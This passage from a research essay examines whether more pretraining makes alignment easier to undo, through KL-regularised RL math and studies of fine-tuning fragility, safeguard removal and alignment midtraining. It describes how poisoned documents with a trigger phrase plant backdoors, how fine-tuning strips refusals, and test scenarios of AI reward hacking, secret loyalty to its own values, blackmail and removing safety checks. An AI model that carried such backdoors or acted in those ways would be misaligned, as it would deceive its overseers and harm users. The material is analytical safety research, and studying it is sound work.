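In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone then trains the aligned model with the opposite reward and the same β, and penalises divergence from the aligned model. The second stage multiplies by exp(−reward/β), so the two factors cancel:

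π₀ × exp(reward/β) × exp(−reward/β) = π₀

Reversing the reward restores any original distribution exactly. With a reward of 1 for refusing and β = 0.2, a model that refuses 5% of the time goes to 89% and back to 5%, and one that refuses 0.1% of the time goes to 13% and back to 0.1%. As in the forward direction, the amount of pretraining matters only through π₀. The reward needed to return to even odds depends on the starting point, as it does with two hypotheses. The model that went from 5% to 89% needs a reversed reward 41% as large as the original, whereas one that started at 20% would need 72%.

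*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the same multiplication for a series of KL-regularised updates, each starting from the previous policy, so the changes add up on the log-odds scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar rule to a practical form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A behaviour's frequency after SFT and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later frequency better than the SFT frequency alone. Some behaviours changed dramatically during training, so even if more pretraining altered the starting point, the reward could easily matter more.

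The exact cancellation depends on which model the penalty is measured from. If the second stage penalised divergence from the base model instead, the opposite reward would push refusals from 89% down to 0.04%, below the original 5%. Training with no reward would return them to 5%, because the base model would be the optimum. This penalty would literally pull the model back towards pretraining, but the developer chooses the penalty, and the strength of the pull depends on β rather than the number of pretraining tokens.

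Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, yet even harmless data can weaken a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews some experiments in which this happened within five steps. Explaining this by counting or weighing hypotheses requires a further assumption, such as a lasting pull or forgetting.

Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training on two equally rewarded responses keeps widening the lead of the one that was more likely at the start. With exact gradients and very small steps, reversing the reward would retrace the path, because every update would change sign. But real training uses sampled responses. In the simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, runs that started with the two responses equally likely ended with very different splits, depending on which response was sampled early. Reversing the reward afterwards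 wouldn't reliably restore the even split.

But when the rewards differ, training can erase the effect of the starting point. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average and cheating earned 1. A model that started out rarely cheating learned the honest solution, but switched to cheating after enough further training.

It is also hard to tell whether two models have the same π₀. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one whose pretraining was designed to instil a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, they scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of the persona's values, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, so two base models can look alike on a test and still respond differently to later training. This doesn't refute the formula,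 which doesn't cover SFT and depends on the probability of every possible response, not just the answers to one test.

### What the scaling claim needs

These calculations best support the version in which larger pretraining runs leave a thinner margin. This version assumes that pretraining adds evidence against the aligned character, that post-training doesn't grow enough to compensate, and that the standard for when alignment is undone stays fixed. Researchers could test it by giving the same post-training to checkpoints from a single pretraining run. The log-odds of aligned answers should fall from one checkpoint to the next, both before and after post-training. If they stay level or rise while alignment still becomes easier to undo, a thinner margin isn't the cause. If a later checkpoint gets enough extra post-training to match an earlier one's log-odds, both should also need the same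 number of opposing examples to reach even odds.

If pretraining instead acts like a large count of prior observations, models with more pretraining should change more slowly, both toward alignment and away from it. Ji and colleagues reported that later TinyLlama checkpoints lost alignment faster, which counts against this version. The amount of pretraining therefore can't explain both why models resist change and why they lose alignment quickly.

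A real pull towards pretraining requires an assumption that is in none of the three calculations. Training towards the pretraining distribution must move a model further than equally informative training away from it, and this advantage must grow with the amount of pretraining. A fair test would train copies of one aligned model in both directions, on examples that are equally improbable under the model. Huang and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on how narrow the model's current answers are, so checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining would need to match in narrowness as well as in safety. If the copies moved equally fast, or the difference between them didn't grow with more pretraining, this form of the scaling claim would fail.

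With more pretraining, a model might also predict more precisely how different characters behave. In the example from the first section, the careful character refuses 90% of dangerous requests, so each lapse subtracts 1.9 from its log-odds. If a model with more pretraining predicts that this character refuses 99% of the time, a lapse subtracts 4.2, while a refusal adds about as much as before. With the same prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the careful character, two lapses after ten refusals, instead of three, are then enough to make it less probable than the obliging character again. But if the model also predicts that the obliging character refuses only 3% of the time, a refusal adds 3.5, and two refusals overcome those prior odds. Alignment would then be quicker to establish as well as to undo. Finding that larger models lose alignment faster but don't acquire it faster would count against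 this explanation.

Even a clear trend in small models might not hold in large ones. Canale proves that when the total effort of alignment is a sum of different power laws, the exponent measured on small models is too low for large ones. Suppose correcting one kind of failure takes 100√N examples and correcting another takes N. At N = 1, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.5. The exponent is 0.75 at N = 10,000 and almost 1 at N = 100 million, because the second kind of failure then accounts for nearly all the examples.

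## What do experiments at different scales show?

When developers scale up a model, they usually give it more weights and pretrain it on more text, and they may or may not increase post-training in proportion. The scaling claim is about the amount of pretraining text, either on its own or relative to post-training, but many experiments compare models of different sizes.

Larger models are often trained on more text because of a common rule of thumb. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding that a given amount of computation is best spent on about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, a model with ten times the weights also trains on ten times the text, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from the effect of text. Many small models now train on far more text than the rule recommends. Llama-2-7B trained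 on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, more than 90 times.

### Longer pretraining at the same size

Springer and colleagues kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. They took checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless answers. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results over three runs.

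The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge tests, than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold depends on tokens per weight, the larger model wouldn't reach it until about 17 trillion.

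Checkpoints from a single pretraining run differ in their latest learning rate as well as in how much text they have seen, because developers lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds. To separate these two factors, Springer and colleagues trained networks of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a network had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, which they call progressive sensitivity.

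With the learning rate tuned separately for each network, longer pretraining eventually worsened predictions of web text on four of six fine-tuning tasks, and performance on the fine-tuning task itself on two. A smaller learning rate can prevent some of the damage, but the network may then learn the new task less well.

They explain the sensitivity with a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the harm from later noise in the weights by at least cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the width of the network. If c is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 back through noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds back 0.1, so a network that will later face this much noise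 would do better if pretraining stopped before it learned the weaker feature.

### A strong prior or fragile weights?

The models that Springer and colleagues pretrained for longer were more fragile, losing more of what they had learned in pretraining when they were fine-tuned. Their predictions of web text got worse, so fine-tuning moved them further from the pretraining distribution. A model with a strong prior should instead change less in response to new data and keep what it learned in pretraining.

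Sensitivity and prior strength are still related. Elastic weight consolidation treats this sensitivity as the strength of the prior on each weight. By this measure, longer pretraining could well leave a stronger prior, and a training method that used this prior would move the weights less. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same sensitivity leads to damage. In the linear network, adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the damage and makes the new task harder to learn, as a strong prior should.

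Springer and colleagues measured general ability, while Ji and colleagues measured how easily a model loses its alignment. Ji and colleagues found that later TinyLlama checkpoints and larger Qwen models lost alignment faster. Growing sensitivity could explain the TinyLlama result without any pull towards pretraining.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes how sensitive weights could affect safety. At first, training on something unrelated, such as maths problems, hardly changes the weights that alignment depends on. The curvature of the loss then bends the path of training towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to alignment early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the minimum damage by 16. If longer pretraining also increased the curvature along these weights, alignment would become easier to damage.

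### Larger models can do more harm without safeguards

Studies of model size disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. It calculates a danger score by multiplying two numbers, the share of dangerous requests the model complies with and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between the scores before and after the safeguards are removed.

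The tests covered Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to 85% in the largest. The gap between original and altered models, measured as compliance multiplied by accuracy, therefore widened with size in both families. At 95% compliance, for example, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest Llama model and 0.81 for the largest.

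This is a serious risk, but it doesn't show that larger models have shallower alignment. The gap would widen even if safeguards were equally easy to remove at every size, because larger models contain more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards took relatively little computation at all sizes, but they did not measure whether larger models need more or fewer opposing examples. Fine-tuning that removed the safeguards also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

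### Does misalignment spread further in larger models?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on insecure code and the other on secure code, and compared their answers to 240 prompts on unrelated subjects. Using the secure copy as the baseline separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning might do.

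Of the 12 open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run, and seven in neither. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers replaced the code with reckless medical advice. The medical advice made every open model they tested misaligned.

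The trend in the code experiments comes mainly from the few models above 200 billion weights. An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues, limited to models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, found a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that both results are consistent with a threshold above 32 billion.

The base and post-trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same size and pretraining. On a 10-point scale, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the post-trained version's alignment score by an average of 3.74 points more than secure code did, but the base version's by only 1.82 points more. Pretraining alone can't explain this difference. Across the models, those that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, even after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size. They interpret this as erosion of existing alignment, but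 acknowledge that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Models with higher starting scores can also lose more points.

The amount of training could account for part of the size trend. Every model trained for about 40 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8, before any misalignment appeared, so most of its training came after it had nearly mastered the task. If larger models generally learn the task sooner, a fixed number of steps gives them more training after that point. Stopping early prevented misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance. The examples were the same, so the evidence in them can't alone determine how far misalignment spreads.

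### Larger models can also be easier to correct

If larger models have stronger priors, correcting them should take more examples. Canale tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. For each unwanted behaviour, Canale trained a small set of added weights and counted the examples needed to bring the behaviour below a fixed rate.

| Behaviour | Rate in the smallest base model | Rate in the largest | Examples needed when size grows tenfold |
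|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% | 96% | No clear change |
| Choosing a false answer | 53% | 12% | About 91% fewer |
| Choosing a risky answer, such as seeking power | 37% to 48% at all sizes | 37% to 48% at all sizes | About 70% fewer |

If scaling leaves a thinner margin for alignment, larger base models must start further from the desired behaviour. In the base models tested, the effect of scale on the prior varied by trait. Larger models agreed with the user more often, but they gave false answers less often, and their rate of risky answers hardly changed.

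Larger models also generally needed fewer examples, though some of this advantage came from their starting point. When Canale asked each model to halve its own rate of false answers instead of reaching a fixed rate, the advantage shrank a lot. For risky answers, the advantage stayed about the same, but the smallest models accounted for much of it, and a repeat with another Qwen family gave a less certain result. The tests used questions with two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about behaviour in conversation.

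Canale also reanalysed experiments by Howe and colleagues on Pythia models, which vary in size but were all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. The number of examples needed to make a text classifier resist attacks fell by about 62% for every tenfold increase in model size. However, the smaller models had a different training schedule, which may have exaggerated the trend.

These results concern making a model better behaved, not undoing its alignment. If larger models need fewer examples to learn in either direction, they will also learn sooner from data that opposes their alignment. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that in small synthetic networks, the fitted prior shifted more slowly as size increased.

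### Does the ratio of new data to old data matter?

The scaling claim often rests on the shrinking share of alignment data in a model's total training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence against this reasoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. Their models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

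Researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. To vary the amount of text at a fixed model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the intended behaviour, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

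Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of ordinary data and poisoned examples, which taught the models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the ordinary data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

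This rules out accounts in which only proportions matter, but a Bayesian could have predicted it. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence about what should follow it. In the counting model, the number of relevant prior observations is close to zero whether the corpus holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. An alignment dataset could have a similar advantage if it teaches the model how to behave in a conversation format that is rare in pretraining text. But ordinary text provides a lot of evidence about how people respond to requests, so alignment data may have more prior evidence to overcome than data about a unique trigger does.

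The grouping of poisoned examples matters as well as their number. When many appeared in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates matters, whereas under Bayes' rule the grouping would make no difference. When they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean data alone, a similar hidden behaviour slowly weakened. They didn't test whether such behaviours survive realistic safety training.

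*LoX* (2025) tested the ratio of alignment data to pretraining data more directly, by varying the amount of alignment data while keeping pretraining fixed. After the aligned models were fine-tuned on maths problems, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model aligned with 22,500 examples, but only 15% against the one aligned with 65,600. This supports the view that more alignment data makes alignment last longer, but the effect could come from either the ratio or the number of examples, since both rise together when pretraining is fixed. Ji and colleagues had found that models with more alignment data lost alignment faster, but their later training taught the opposite behaviour, whereas maths problems contain no unsafe answers.

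### Post-training is no longer always small

The thesis also assumes that post-training is tiny compared with pretraining. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported that AI companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning relative to pretraining. That has since changed for some models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model whose post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model. For its successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computation. Some of that training may have been further text prediction on code, a step Cursor has used before reinforcement learning.

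Cursor builds on models that other companies pretrained, so its proportions may not be typical. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training produced all the gains over 18 months. In this case, post-training grew while pretraining stayed the same. Experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) give a reason to expect this. Spending most of the total budget on pretraining worked best when the budget was low, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew.

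Reinforcement learning can take up a larger share of training computation without supplying an equally large share of the evidence. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that it uses computation very inefficiently. When a model writes a 10,000-token solution and receives a reward of 1 or 0, the reward carries at most one bit of information. In pretraining, a document of the same length gives the model 10,000 predictions to learn from.

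Much of this training also has little to do with alignment. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be honest and harmless. Post-training could therefore use most of a model's training computation and still include few examples that distinguish a careful assistant from an obliging one. If the coding and science training comes after the safety training, it could even undo some of the safety training's effects. The thesis depends on how much evidence about the assistant's character pretraining provides relative to post-training, which neither token counts nor computation measures.

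### What else changes with scale

The most important confound is that larger models tend to learn more from each example. If one model stops refusing after half as many opposing examples as another, its alignment may be shallower, or it may learn everything twice as fast.

Learning rates create a similar problem. The same learning rate can change a large model more than a small one, or a late checkpoint more than an early one. Choosing the best rate for each model is fairer in one way, but then the models are trained differently. Schreiber and Goldstein set the rate separately for each model, so the trend they found across model sizes could partly reflect those choices.

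Released models differ in post-training as well as size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found that safety scores rose with size up to about 4 billion weights, but that the balance between safety and usefulness depended mainly on a model's post-training strategy. In the study by Dombrowski and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight Llama model complied with far more dangerous requests than its smaller and larger relatives, even with its safeguards intact. With only five sizes, one such model can create or hide a trend.

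Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but most use models with no more than about 10 billion weights. Springer and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion, and Souly and colleagues up to 13 billion. The studies of larger models relied on released models whose pretraining the researchers couldn't vary.

### Which predictions fit the results?

If the prior acts like a growing count of observations, longer-trained models should be slower to change in both directions. The size of the shifts that Arora and colleagues measured fits this prediction. The growing sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found and the results on correcting larger models count against it. The constant number of poisoned documents is compatible with it, because ordinary text provides little evidence about the trigger.

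The thinner-margin account fits the results better, but only for some behaviours. It could hold for agreeing with users, which became more common in larger base models, but not for false answers, which became rarer. These comparisons also don't show what would happen if developers varied only the amount of pretraining.

A pull towards pretraining is consistent with the faster loss of alignment that Ji and colleagues found. It doesn't fit the loss of pretraining ability in overtrained models, and it isn't needed to explain the results on model size. The evidence best fits two simpler ideas: larger models often learn from fewer examples, whatever those examples teach, and very long pretraining can make a small model's weights easier to damage. Either can make alignment easier to undo without a special preference for the pretraining distribution.

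### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could pretrain nine models from scratch, one for each combination of 1, 3 or 10 billion weights and 0.3, 1 or 3 trillion tokens. All nine would train on the same mix of documents and end with the learning rate at zero. Pretraining them would take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations in total, by the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 18 times as much as the largest run by Souly and colleagues.

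Each base model would then receive 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 alignment examples. If the ratio of pretraining tokens to alignment examples determines how long alignment lasts, it should last about as long in a model with 3 trillion tokens and 100,000 examples as in a model of the same size with 0.3 trillion tokens and 10,000 examples. If the number of examples determines it, alignment should last equally long in models of the same size with 10,000 examples at all three amounts of pretraining. Another set of models would train until they reached the same log-odds of refusing dangerous requests, so that differences in the starting margin couldn't explain the results.

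The researchers would next make three copies of every aligned model. One would train on answers that oppose its alignment. Another would learn a harmless habit that was initially as improbable as those answers, such as writing dates in an unusual format. The last would train on unrelated text that none of the models had seen. The researchers would repeat each test at several learning rates to see whether the rate affected the result.

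If models with more pretraining lose their refusals faster but also learn the date format faster by the same factor, they are quicker learners in general. If only the loss of refusals speeds up, and the copies' predictions also move closer to those of their base models, that would be strong evidence for elasticity. If the copies trained on unrelated text lose both their refusals and their ability to predict web text, the cause is fragile weights. If they lose their refusals but their predictions return to the base model's, something in pretraining is pulling them back.

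## Can alignment be built into the prior during pretraining?

If a model's odds of being a careful assistant rather than an obliging one depend on what its pretraining documents imply about assistants, developers can change those documents as well as using post-training.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens of ordinary text or code, and tried to keep them from reproducing offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code.

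They compared five ways of using these scores, and conditional training worked best overall. It puts one marker before text that scores well and another before text that scores badly, and the model learns to predict both kinds of text. Users then start their prompts with the marker for good text. The average estimated probability of toxic output was 0.1%, compared with 1.4% for an ordinary model, and performance on other tasks was about the same.

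The model learns P(text | good) directly from labelled data. KL-regularised reinforcement learning can target a similar distribution, but only by adjusting an already pretrained model.

Korbak and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way and switched to conditional training for only the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. These models produced much more offensive text than the model that used the markers throughout. The researchers concluded that learning good behaviour from the start is more effective than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the models that switched late saw only half or a tenth as many labelled tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

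### Stories about AI systems

Tice and colleagues changed the descriptions of AI in the pretraining documents. Web text, from science fiction to safety research, contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI might learn from these accounts to behave the same way, a risk known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

To test this, they wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. They drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well, and about as many in which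 it behaves badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

Tice and colleagues then trained four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed aligned AI for one version and misaligned AI for the other. All four versions had the same post-training. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the article questions.

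| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt | Change in log-odds of an aligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% | +0.4 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% | +1.0 |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% | −0.4 |

The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last column is calculated from the two columns without the system prompt.

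Training on the documents about aligned AI also cut misaligned answers to the textbook questions, from 40% to 6% in the base model, even though no document had been written to match the situations in those questions. It lowered the model's average score across seven tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points.

The synthetic documents made up only 1% of pretraining, but they contained 5.5 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in SFT. They also dealt with the same choices as the test, whereas the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information. The experiment therefore shows that a large, closely targeted dataset had more effect on the test questions than post-training aimed at something else.

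Other training can also produce low rates of misaligned answers on this test. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, gave them 17% of the time without the system prompt and 8% with it.

### Why the changes don't add up

The same post-training changed the log-odds by different amounts in different versions, from −0.4 to +1.0. If a model were weighing two fixed hypotheses about the assistant, the change would be the same in every version. The calculation is rough, because it treats thousands of questions as one and the prompts before and after post-training differed slightly. But the pattern is the same with a system prompt closer to the one used for the base models.

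The model trained on documents about misaligned AI changed most in post-training, and ended up better aligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If we view the model as a mixture of characters, the documents may have taught it in detail how the misaligned character behaves, as well as changing that character's weight. Each example of good behaviour would then have been stronger evidence against that character.

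The model trained on documents about aligned AI worsened from 9% to 13% without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the documents, which are about deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples, which are about misuse. On a Bayesian reading, irrelevant examples should not have changed the odds, so the decline looks more like forgetting. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so chance may also account for some of these differences.

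The benefit was narrow in other ways. Adding hundreds of millions of tokens of fiction about virtuous AI companions helped much less than the targeted documents. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the versions on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

### What happens after further fine-tuning?

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and all the models stayed close to where post-training had left them. If aligned models reverted towards their pretraining behaviour, the ordinary model should have moved back towards 45% misaligned answers, and the model pretrained with aligned documents towards 9%. An early draft had reported a reversion after about 120 million tokens, but the team dropped the claim when the longer run didn't reproduce it.

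This counts against elasticity as Ji and colleagues proposed it, but the test was mild. The models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions twice, in midtraining and in SFT, so they may have had little left to learn from them.

A better prior did not protect the models from harmful training. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently less misaligned than the others. The documents about aligned AI had given their model a lead of only about 2 in log-odds before post-training. If each harmful example subtracted even 0.1, twenty would cancel that lead.

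### A test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same idea on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on as many documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

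As expected, the copy trained on text about aligned AI did best on the two-option questions, and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI did worst. But all three models gave more aligned answers than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The gap was narrower still on the textbook questions.

The ranking did not hold in seven tests of conversation, which covered behaviors including deception in real ChatGPT conversations, willingness to blackmail, and removal of safety checks. The two copies trained on documents about AI scored about the same on five of the tests. The copy that read about aligned AI did better on the blackmail test, and the copy that read about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every test, so the benefit may have come from reading about alignment, whether the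 AI in the documents was aligned or misaligned.

In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models didn't differ significantly. Reinforcement learning on maths and code affected the results of the conversation and agent tests more than the documents did.

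### Why did the two studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies tested the effect. Both found it on questions like those in the documents, but Tice and colleagues didn't test long conversations or agentic tasks because their small models couldn't handle them. Their weak results with fiction already suggested that the effect fades as the test becomes less like the training text.

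The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI used 340 million synthetic tokens, far fewer than the 5.5 billion in Tice and colleagues' main experiment, and suggested that this might have been too few. But Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw only about 500 million, all late in training, and these improved too, though a larger model might need more.

The studies also used different post-training. Tice and colleagues used SFT and preference optimisation, and their models answered without reasoning first. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and let the models reason before they answered or acted.

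*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the effect of midtraining depends on the training that follows it. In its experiments, models assign ships to trade routes in an invented world, either by maximising profit or by following a charter of seven rules. During midtraining, some models read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. All the models were then trained on cases where both methods led to the same choice of ship. When this training used SFT, midtraining raised the rate of charter-following in cases of conflict by 34 points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, it raised the rate by only 8. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

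The formula for KL-regularised reinforcement learning can't explain this, because it covers only one prompt at a time. Picking the cheapest ship may be an easier rule to learn than the charter, so reinforcement learning would lead to that rule whatever text the model was trained on beforehand.

### When post-training contradicts the prior

In the same invented world, the prior from midtraining mattered when the SFT examples were ambiguous. A model of about 100 billion weights was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents, then fine-tuned on 8,192 ambiguous examples. It followed the charter in 90% of conflicts if the documents were about the charter, and chose profit in 92% if they were about profit. Bayes' rule predicts this, because examples that fit both motives equally well don't change the motives' relative odds.

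Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the correct answer contradicted what the model had read. The rate at which the first model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate at which the other model sought profit fell from 92% to 46%. The first model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

A few ten-thousandths as much text produced this change, but exact Bayesian updating would have produced an even larger one, so the result doesn't show that the prior was weak. If a charter-follower picks the profitable ship in 5% of conflicts and a profit-seeker picks it in 95%, each contrary example shifts the log-odds by ln 19, or about 2.9, and 164 of them shift the log-odds by more than 480. That would outweigh any realistic prior, so a Bayesian considering only these two motives would have switched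 completely.

A good prior should therefore help most with behaviour that post-training doesn't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues also tested this, using SFT examples that covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the whole charter helped with the other two rules, but not reliably. Compliance with them rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gain shrank when the researchers removed examples of those two rules in action from the documents and left only descriptions.

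A prior can also fail because it conflicts with something else the model has learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added midtraining documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable. They hoped that models that later learned to reward hack would not take this as evidence of a bad character. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling them during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this.

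Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can predictably steer a model when they add a new association, but do not reliably override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that false facts were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge. The charter in the shipping experiment was fictional and had no earlier associations to overcome, so real values may be harder to instil.

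### Removing harmful text

Filtering is the simplest way to change the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering pretraining data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Tice and colleagues write that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of chosen technical subjects. Someone who wants to restore the dangerous knowledge then has to supply it, whereas a few examples may be enough to restore a behaviour that the model has only learned to avoid.

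Filtering pretraining data is less suited to teaching good behaviour than adding good examples. In the base model, removing discussion of AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples cut them to 9%. Filtering also discarded 9.3% of the pretraining text. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, filtering made little further difference after post-training.

Removing everything harmful from the pretraining data can make a model less safe. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. A model that has never read about a danger may not recognise that it should refuse a request involving it.

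### Early or late?

Tice and colleagues also varied when the model saw the synthetic documents. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers in the base model and then after post-training with the system prompt. For the ordinary model, the rates were 45% and 34%.

| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
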